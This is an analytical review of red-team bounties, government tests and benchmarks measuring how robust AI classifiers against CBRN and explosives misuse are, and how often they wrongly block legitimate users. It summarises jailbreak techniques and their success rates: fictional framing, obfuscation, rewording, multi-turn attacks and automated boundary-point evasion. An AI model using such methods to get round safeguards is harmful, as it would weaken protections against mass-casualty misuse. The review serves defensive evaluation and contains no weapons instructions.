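A version close to what Anthropic could deploy lasted less than a week, while the stricter prototype survived a similar amount of effort. Anthropic may well have traded robustness for fewer refusals, but these results are weak evidence of that. They differ by a single universal jailbreak, and the two tests used different questions and covered different weapons.

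Anthropic argues that the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

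The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader with some corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

### Comparing four systems

Cunningham and colleagues published a second set of red-team results in 2026, covering the four classifier designs that Anthropic had developed by then. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. This standard is less strict than the one for a universal jailbreak, which has to get answers to all eight.

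| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

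The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. If the expected number of findings is *λ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λᵏ* / *k*!.

The upper limit is the value of *λ* at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count no higher than the observed one. The newest system had one finding, so its upper limit solves *e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*) = 0.025, which gives *λ* = 5.57. Its lower limit is the value at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count of one or more, which is *λ* = 0.025. Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives the interval in the last row.

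All four intervals include the range from 10.0 to 20.5 vulnerabilities per million queries. The four systems together had 21 vulnerabilities in about 1.69 million queries, or 12.4 per million, which is within that range. The counts are therefore consistent with the redesigns having made no difference to robustness.

The systems may still differ in robustness even though their intervals overlap, and combining the three newer ones gives a somewhat clearer result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four systems had the same underlying rate, the oldest would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better, but very weak evidence about which of them is best. The data don't justify ranking the newest system first, because one more vulnerability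 would have doubled its rate.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because queries aren't independent trials. A red teamer may send thousands of small variations on the same idea, each based on how the classifier responded to the last. In the test of the newest system, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two per minute, so few of the attempts can have been new ideas.

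Successes can also cluster, because one person may turn a single weakness into several reports and participants may share ideas. If the oldest system's 13 vulnerabilities came from only five separate discoveries, the upper end of the 95% interval for the discovery rate would be about seven times the lower end, instead of about three times. Nobody can calculate a realistic interval unless Cunningham and colleagues publish results for each participant.

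The number of queries also depends on the programme's rules. For the two newest systems, Anthropic stopped charging queries against participants' credits. This could encourage people to send more queries for each idea, which would lower the rate per query even if the system were no safer. But Anthropic also gave these participants sample questions with their rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and increased the payments for more universal attacks, which should have made the attackers more effective. It also replaced four of the eight questions, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude. The published totals don't show which way these differences shifted the comparison overall.

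Discovery times don't settle which system is most robust. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. No attack in the bounty got all eight answers from either of the two newest systems, but the high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average, and the one in the newest system took 30.

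Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four, but it is the time taken by that system's only finding. A system with 13 findings has 13 chances to produce a quick one, so its minimum will tend to be shorter even if its weaknesses are no easier to find.

### Attackers outside the bounties

Bounty hunters are useful stand-ins for real attackers, but weaker in some ways. Anthropic selected participants partly for their ethical judgement. It paid them once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, so they had less reason to keep improving it. They could also earn more by satisfying the grader than by finding what a weapons maker would need. A well-funded group could work for longer, combine several specialists and keep its successful methods secret.

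In other ways, bounty hunters have an easier task. Participants in Anthropic's programmes had information about the system and could learn whether their answers passed, while real attackers usually have less feedback and may lose their accounts. These advantages and disadvantages don't exactly offset each other, so we can't convert a low vulnerability rate in a bounty into the probability that a determined adversary will fail.

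Anthropic's bounty for its cascade of two exchange classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reader who saw only the bounty result would have overestimated the system's robustness.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported fully automated evasion of the strongest classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. It recommended monitoring many interactions together as well as checking each one.

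*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) found that evading a classifier doesn't necessarily make a capable Claude model much less accurate on harmless biology questions. This finding limits how far we can generalize from the large losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured when Claude Opus 4 disguised its answers. However, most of the jailbreaks tested in the 2026 paper don't defeat current production classifiers.

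### Government tests

Government testers have found weaknesses more consistently than bounty hunters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the main developers. The institute's staff found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

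The institute also found that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. It compared two unnamed models, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded on 98% of requests. Defeating the newer model's safeguards required a new attack and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times as long. That attack succeeded on 89% of requests.

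This is probably the clearest public evidence of progress, but it compares only two models. The tests covered all of each model's safeguards, including its own refusals, so classifiers may account for only part of the improvement. The success rates also measure how often the models complied, not whether a novice could use the answers.

Protection varied across systems and types of misuse. For one model, experts took 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for a non-biological category of harm and five hours to develop one for biological misuse. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. It attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences. In a public competition involving AI agents, the models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack,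 so there is little reason to expect a more capable model to have better safeguards.

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's system. They don't publish the individual results or name the outside experts who defeated the cascade. Outsiders therefore have the UK institute's general finding from tests of many systems, but no government vulnerability rate for a named classifier to compare with the bounty results.

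### System cards and OpenAI's bounties

Developers publish some of their own safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI ran them on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure how well the model itself refuses. OpenAI says the classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but these tests can't measure by how much.

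The tests address two weaknesses of a fixed set of prompts. In the first test, attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. The second used automated attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. If it independently gave unsafe help in 1% of attempts, it would pass 90% of the time against 10 attempts but only 37% against 100. When an attacker can keep trying, this is a more realistic measure than the average refusal rate. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. A comparable test of the complete system, with the classifiers switched on, would better measure what an attacker faces.

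OpenAI has also run several biology bounties. In July 2025, it opened applications for one that offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that September, set the same kind of ten-question challenge for GPT-5 and offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several different jailbreaks.

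OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, kept the $25,000 reward but required answers to five questions instead of ten. A jailbreak with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. Results from the two programmes would therefore not be directly comparable, even if OpenAI published them.

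In July 2026, OpenAI turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). None of these announcements gives results. Participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which in the earlier programmes covered prompts, responses and findings. The higher reward might mean that nobody had claimed the old one, or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted to find more weaknesses. The programmes may well have helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, but they give outsiders no evidence of how robust those safeguards are.

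OpenAI can reasonably keep the attacks secret, but it could still publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of universal jailbreaks they found, as Anthropic did, without revealing how the attacks work.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers don't claim that their classifiers are unbeatable. Anthropic responded to the successful attacks by saying that jailbreaks take far more effort to find when the classifiers are in use, and that it can use other defences alongside them. Repeated blocks can alert Anthropic that someone is searching for a jailbreak, and the company can then update the classifier.

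OpenAI similarly combines trained refusals with detection, monitoring and enforcement for biology, and says it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on today's leading models can delay widespread misuse, even though other developers will eventually match those models' capabilities at lower cost and some won't protect them well. Society can use this delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

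Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of how partial protection might help. If making a weapon takes *N* steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They based the 60% on their most successful red teamer and describe the model as an illustration.

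The result depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent, and that assumption fails if one style of prompt works on most questions. The model is more convincing for a novice with an unreliable jailbreak than for a specialist, who may need only partial answers.

The argument about how hard attacks are rests on three claims that developers could test separately. The most basic is that finding a jailbreak takes a lot of work. The hours reported by successful attackers understate that work because they leave out everyone who failed. The person who found the newest system's vulnerability spent 30 hours on it, but the participants spent 1,736 hours in total, so a typical participant who spent 30 hours would have found nothing.

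The total is also an imprecise estimate of the effort required, because one finding in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with rates from about one in 310 hours to one in 69,000. To narrow that range, developers would need to repeat the test on successive systems with similar attackers and the same rules, and record the hours of those who gave up. They would also need to test people with different levels of skill. A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks, which might stop a novice but would be a minor obstacle for a state weapons programme.

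The effort an attack takes also depends on whether attackers have to discover a jailbreak or can copy one. The UK institute's 10-minute success used a weakness that was already public, so that time excludes the original discovery. A developer could measure the effort of reusing a known jailbreak by giving one to testers and timing how long they take to adapt it after each update.

Testing the claim about detection requires ordinary accounts and normal enforcement, including bans. The test should measure how often the company detects an attacker before they obtain a full set of harmful answers, and how often it wrongly investigates legitimate users. Testers should be able to spread their attempts over several accounts, as a real attacker would. Anthropic blocked scientists in September 2026, which is evidence that its monitoring catches some cases, but real cases alone can't show how many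 it missed.

Repair is probably the easiest of the three to measure. A developer could publish how long it took to block a jailbreak after learning of it, then have independent testers try the original and new variations. OpenAI already checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. For cyberattacks, it also reports that it improved GPT-5.6's protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated red teaming. An attacker may need little effort to get around a repair that stops only the exact attack reported. Each discovery should make the next one harder if the repair also stops unfamiliar variations without blocking more legitimate users.

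## Do results differ across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive content?

Results differ across the five categories, but most published results can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. Benchmarks usually grade a chatbot's replies to prompts, and a refusal may come from the chatbot's own training or from a separate classifier.

Suppose one system's trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and its guard catches half of the rest. In another system, the trained refusals stop half and the guard catches 90% of the rest. Both systems stop 95% and would get the same benchmark score. But if a jailbreak switched off the trained refusals, the first guard would let through 50% of harmful requests and the second 10%.

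Differences in refusal rates between domains are hard to interpret. A system that refuses nuclear questions more often than chemical ones may have a better nuclear classifier or more training on nuclear refusals, or its testers may have written cruder nuclear prompts.

### Benchmarks covering several domains

*FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), contains 500 adversarial prompts that experienced red teamers wrote by hand. Scale AI supplies data and tests to AI developers. The benchmark has 180 prompts about CBRNE weapons, including 65 on explosives, 47 on radiological and nuclear weapons combined, 37 on chemical and 30 on biological weapons.

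Each prompt has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the response contains. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is final. A response's score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the model's risk score is the average over all prompts. This isn't an attack success rate, because an average of 40 could mean that 40% of responses met the whole rubric or that every response met 40% of it.

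Knight and colleagues compared the graders' majority verdict with human labels and found a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 93.9%. On CBRNE content, the verdict matched the labels 88.4% of the time, slightly less often than in the benchmark's two other domains. But the red teamers lacked deep subject expertise, so this agreement is weak evidence that the graders can recognise instructions that would work. The three graders were also among the 26 models tested, although the majority vote limits the effect of any one grader favouring its own answers.

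Every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The paper breaks down both scores for five open-weight models. These scores probably reflect training more than filtering, because people often run such models without a separate guard.

| Model | Risk score, CBRNE | Risk score, all topics | Over-refusal, CBRNE | Over-refusal, all topics |
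|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 60.6 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 47.0 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 22.7 | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Scores depended far more on the model than on the topic. On CBRNE content, each of the five models scored within 2.4 points of its overall score, while the highest- and lowest-scoring models were 54 points apart.

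Knight and colleagues describe biology as especially difficult for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 70.2 on biology and 66.3 overall. With only 30 biology prompts, that gap is too small to interpret. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the margin of error on the biology average would be about 14 points.

The over-refusal scores are also less reassuring than they look, because the harmless counterparts mostly ask for historical or educational information. Such requests are much easier to recognise as harmless than a working virologist's questions.

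These scores come from models dating from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which later generations have since replaced. Among the tested models, newer ones weren't reliably safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had the lowest overall risk score, at 14.1, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who picked the most compliant model for each prompt would have reached a risk score of 89.0, higher than any single model's.

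A second benchmark separates radiological from nuclear content. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) at the AI-security vendor Enkrypt AI tested ten models on the 180 CBRNE prompts from FORTRESS and 200 new ones, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent each prompt directly, in an obfuscated form and inside an elaborate fictional frame. On the new prompts, the median model gave an unsafe response to 33.8% of direct requests, 51.5% of obfuscated ones and 86.0% of framed ones.

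The paper's headline range of 2% to 96% runs from the best model's lowest rate for any type of request to the worst model's highest. With all types combined, rates still ranged from 13% for Claude Opus 4 to 94% for Mistral Small.

Two raters labelled the responses, and arbitration settled their disagreements. The paper describes this as human judgement and reports a κ (kappa) of 0.87, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

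About 57% of responses were unsafe overall. Two raters guessing in that proportion would agree 51% of the time, so a κ of 0.87 means the raters agreed on roughly 94% of responses. This agreement is good, and it is better evidence than an unchecked automated grader would provide.

However, the raters were consistent in applying a fairly broad definition of "unsafe", which included responses that only repeated harmful content from the prompt. The fictional frame also doubled the rate of unsafe responses to the *harmless* FORTRESS prompts, perhaps because it led models to add harmful material or because it made innocent answers look worse to the raters. The 86% therefore can't be read as the share of requests that produced useful weapons instructions.

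Kumar and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial keyword filters. Their results are consistent with that, but poorly generalised refusal training would produce the same pattern, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Here are their results by domain:

| Domain | Median rate of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 71.3% |
| Biological | 65.7% |
| Radiological | 58.2% |
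| Nuclear | 55.1% |

All ten models received the same 50 prompts per domain, so a few unusually easy chemistry prompts would have raised every model's chemical rate. The models' rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems.

Biological safeguards appear stronger in newer tests. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives in recent models but none for biology, although its grader missed many harmful answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one model's biological safeguards took far longer to break than its safeguards in another category. Kumar and colleagues ran their tests in the second quarter of 2025, before OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology and chemistry. Results most likely changed because developers have since put much more work into biology than into other domains. If so, differences between domains reflect developers'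 priorities more than the inherent difficulty of classifying each subject.

### A biology classifier and its matched test

Biology does have one inherent difficulty, because some of the dangerous output isn't in ordinary language. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin proteins. A model can answer such a request with a string of letters representing amino acids, which a reader can't judge by eye. The researchers therefore used biological software to check whether each sequence resembled a natural protein and whether it was likely to be toxic. They didn't make any of the proteins, so the results are predictions.

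The share of requests that produced a plausible sequence predicted to be toxic ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Refusal rates were a poor guide to this risk. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced such sequences about 24% of the time. Ten models refused no requests, but some of them rarely produced such sequences because they weren't good enough at designing proteins. An upgrade could make these models more dangerous without changing their refusal rates.

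Language models were very poor at grading these sequences. Quan and colleagues asked five models whether each of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs was a genuine biosecurity threat. Of the 320 sequences that had failed the software's safety checks, four of the models caught at most four each. The fifth caught 56 but also raised 49 false alarms. A classifier that only reads text would probably have the same difficulty with a bare sequence, although it could still read the request, which is written in words.

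The researchers' own classifier, BioSafe-Guard, therefore reads only the prompt. They started with a small language model already trained on biomedical papers and fine-tuned it on 300 requests for toxin designs and 300 for harmless proteins. In cross-validation, where the classifier scores examples it was not trained on, 99.0% of the toxin requests scored above 0.9 and 97.7% of the harmless ones scored below 0.1. On new prompts, it caught 624 of the 631 toxin requests (98.9%) and blocked 3 of 300 harmless ones (1.0%).

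Near-perfect separation of this kind can come from an easy test. The harmful and harmless prompts came from the same protein database, and a language model expanded both the same way. The main systematic difference was that one group described toxins. Quan and colleagues also filtered the harmless test set to remove prompts that mentioned toxins or pathogens. A classifier could do very well by learning the vocabulary, without learning anything about dangerous intent.

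An appendix to Quan and colleagues' paper is more informative than the main result. They reworded 50 of the toxin requests in four ways and tested five guards on them.

| Guard | Caught, original wording | Caught, least effective rewording | Caught, most effective rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 52.0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.5% | 52% | 0% |
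| BERT-base classifier | 97.8% | 98% | 54% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 96% | 80% |

The BERT-base classifier was trained on the same 600 prompts as BioSafe-Guard but started from a model without biomedical training. The two were about one percentage point apart on the original wording and 26 points apart under the most effective rewording, so the difference between them was almost invisible in the original test. The reworded sample is small, with 95% intervals of about 67–89% for BioSafe-Guard and 40–67% for the BERT-base classifier, but the contrast is still fairly convincing.

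Matched tests can also miss false positives. A larger BERT classifier, trained on the same data, blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests. But when Quan and colleagues used it to screen ordinary biology exam questions for Gemini 3 Flash, the model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, because the classifier blocked questions unlike those in its training set. BioSafe-Guard reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

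The rewording test included only harmful requests, so it can't show how often BioSafe-Guard would block a real researcher who writes in the same styles. The seven requests that BioSafe-Guard missed in the original test suggest that harmful requests will be hard to separate from legitimate ones. All seven concerned proteins that the database lists as toxins but that scientists also study for uses such as new antibiotics and diabetes research.

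The same experiment showed that a model's trained refusals can fail when requests are reworded, even if it refuses almost all of the originals. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests, but on the 50 reworded ones it produced plausible, predicted-toxic sequences 40% to 52% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced none under any of the four rewordings.

Quan and colleagues also spread harmful requests over four turns in 90 conversations. BioSafe-Guard, which reads each turn separately, had flagged 51.1% of the conversations after the first turn and 97.8% after the third. A conversation counted as flagged if any turn triggered the classifier, so more turns also create more chances for a false positive. If each turn had an independent 1% false positive rate, BioSafe-Guard would flag about 4% of harmless four-turn conversations.

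### Biological questions over several turns

News reports in July 2026 made multi-turn attacks on biological safeguards sound highly successful. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco researchers obtained potentially dangerous biological-weapons answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, but it gives no success rate. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 88% in its headline.

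That figure almost certainly isn't a rate for biology. It matches the highest multi-turn result in Cisco's own report from two months earlier, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which covers all kinds of harm, from hate speech to fraud. That result, 88.30%, is for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots in the Journal's account.

Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, so a single-prompt score can understate or overstate a model's vulnerability to multi-turn attacks.

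The multi-turn rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If one attack in five succeeded in every conversation, the rate would be 20% even though every conversation had produced a harmful answer. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them. They tested the models without the filters that products may add, so their results provide little evidence about classifiers.

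The report is even less informative about CBRNE content. The closest category it names is bomb threats, and writing one is a very different task from explaining how to build a bomb. Across all 15 models, 2 of 54 bomb-threat attacks succeeded (3.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%).

Biosecurity specialists who experimented with chatbots told The New York Times that several had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Because the specialists are well qualified to judge the answers, accounts like these can show that safeguards sometimes fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often or to compare biology with another domain.

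### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the only domain where a government agency has helped build a classifier and the developer has published its error rates. Anthropic built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories. The classifier applies a list of indicators that a conversation is dangerous. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA developed the list from the results of a year spent red-teaming Claude.

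The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could freely share its data. Anthropic says it instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic test cases. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 and that the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. This is an unusually strong check, because few people outside government are qualified to make those judgements.

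In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries and had no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. If all three figures describe the same test, they also reveal what was in it. With no false positives, every error was a missed query, so

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%.

A set of 300 prompts would then contain about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 harmless ones. The classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, which is encouraging but statistically consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 3.6%.

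A rate that low can still be a problem in live use because almost every conversation is harmless. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the false positive rate were 1%, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. FedScoop notes that the system could flag people who aren't trying to misuse the model, and Anthropic gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse.

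Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on Claude traffic when it announced the work in August 2025, as part of its wider system for identifying misuse. Axios reports that the classifier initially covered a limited amount of traffic. Anthropic says early data suggested it worked well on real conversations, which is a weaker claim than a measured error rate. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers.

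The nuclear classifier's 94.8% detection rate comes from synthetic prompts modelled on the NNSA's examples. Someone disguising a nuclear question would try to make it unlike those prompts. BioSafe-Guard's drop from 98.9% to 80% is a good reason not to assume that the nuclear classifier would detect disguised requests at the same rate.

### Uneven coverage of the five domains

Benchmark writers and classifier developers have focused on different domains. The table covers the two benchmarks above and the main published tests of deployed or deployable safeguards.

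| Domain | FORTRESS prompts | New prompts from Kumar and colleagues | Main tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 37 | 50 | Anthropic's CBRN bounties, fixed attack set and public challenge |
| Biological | 30 | 50 | Anthropic's CBRN bounties, UK government tests, OpenAI's bounties (results unpublished) |
| Radiological | 47, shared with nuclear | 50 | Anthropic's CBRN bounties |
| Nuclear | 47, shared with radiological | 50 | Anthropic's CBRN bounties and the synthetic test with the NNSA |
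| Explosives | 65 | 0 | FAR.AI's leaderboard, which tests whole systems in all the weapons domains |

People trying to defeat real safeguards have focused by far the most on biology. The most detailed public record of a classifier is for chemical weapons, because Anthropic published its chemical rules and ran a public challenge on them. Independent researchers would struggle to do the same for nuclear weapons, since secrecy law restricts the material they would need.

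Explosives have the most prompts in FORTRESS but the least evidence about classifiers. Anthropic's papers describe its classifiers as covering CBRN, not explosives, and OpenAI's two-tier monitor filters for biology. Both companies' chatbots may still refuse to help with bombs because of their training or a more general violence filter. But neither company appears to have published a detection rate for a classifier on explosives, so the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for explosives may not have had to bypass a specialised classifier.

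Developers may give explosives lower priority because a conventional bomb usually kills fewer people than a successful biological attack could. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds and OpenAI's High designation in this area fit that explanation, since they all concern chemical and biological capability. That may be a reasonable way to rank catastrophic risks, but far more people could probably use bomb-making instructions than could make a working pathogen.

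Classifier performance on radiological content is less clear. Anthropic's CBRN classifiers cover radiological weapons by name, but the company's published rules concern chemical weapons, and its figures for the NNSA project concern nuclear-weapons queries. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so questions about one may have little in common with questions about a warhead. Good results on nuclear content therefore don't establish that a classifier would catch questions about radiological devices.

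A proper comparison would use the same system and the same families of attack in all five domains, with the guard on and off. It would also need many more prompts than existing benchmarks have. A tester would need about 290 independent prompts in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 20% and 30%. That is nearly ten times as many as FORTRESS has for biology.

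## What do classifiers miss and wrongly block in real use?

Test sets include many harmful prompts to measure recall. In the nuclear classifier's synthetic test, roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful. The share in live traffic is tiny, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the prompts blocked would come from chatbot users with harmless requests.

### Why most flags are wrong

In a hypothetical set of 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of these and misses 5. If it flags 0.05% of all exchanges, it flags 5,000, of which 4,905 are harmless, so its precision is 1.9%.

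By most standards this is an excellent classifier, since it flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Precision is low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. If *π* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*) × *F*).

Half the flags would be correct if the guard wrongly flagged 95 of 10 million exchanges instead of 4,905 and still caught as many harmful ones. If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same guard's precision would rise to about 16%. Even at 1.9% precision, a flag is useful evidence because it raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 53.

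Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges, but each additional catch comes with more wrongly blocked harmless exchanges than the last. The figures below are also invented, and the middle row shows the guard just described.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 4,905 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
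| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,901 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 266 harmless ones for each. Lowering it further to low catches four more and wrongly flags about 11,250 harmless ones for each. A developer who fears a catastrophe might still choose the low threshold. But the extra catches prevent harm only if the person can't get the same help by asking again or using another model.

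A company can estimate its guard's precision by having staff read flagged exchanges. At ten minutes each, though, 5,000 flags would take more than 800 hours. Recall is much harder to measure. The five misses are among 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one. Developers therefore publish flag or refusal rates for live traffic and estimate recall from red-team tests.

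### Live refusal rates and who bears them

Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real exchanges without blocking any. The 2025 classifiers had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. On 10 million exchanges, these rates would mean 5,000 flags under the newer system and 38,000 extra refusals under the older one.

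The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different traffic. The older figure also covers only chemical weapons, while the newer system screens for all CBRN content, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. Neither figure applies to models such as Fable 5, for which Anthropic chose a much broader classifier.

An average over all users also hides who gets blocked. Most people never ask about virology or organic synthesis, so their harmless exchanges are rarely flagged and pull the average down. Suppose professional biologists and chemists send 20,000 of the 10 million exchanges but receive 4,000 of the 5,000 flags. The average flag rate is 0.05%, but the guard interrupts 20% of their exchanges and 0.01% of everyone else's.

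Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its own tests.

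The 85% reduction is also an average. Anthropic expected the improvement to help mainly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" flagged harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no recall figures from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

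### Refusals of routine biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that measures the burden on working biologists more directly. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. One asks for peptides that bind to a snake toxin, the kind of work that leads to antivenoms. The red-team tasks are fictional requests with innocent wording, and an AI agent can discover the hazard only by analysing the attached data.

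The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets it read files and run tools. They counted API refusals, where the provider's filter blocks the request, separately from model refusals, where the model itself declines.

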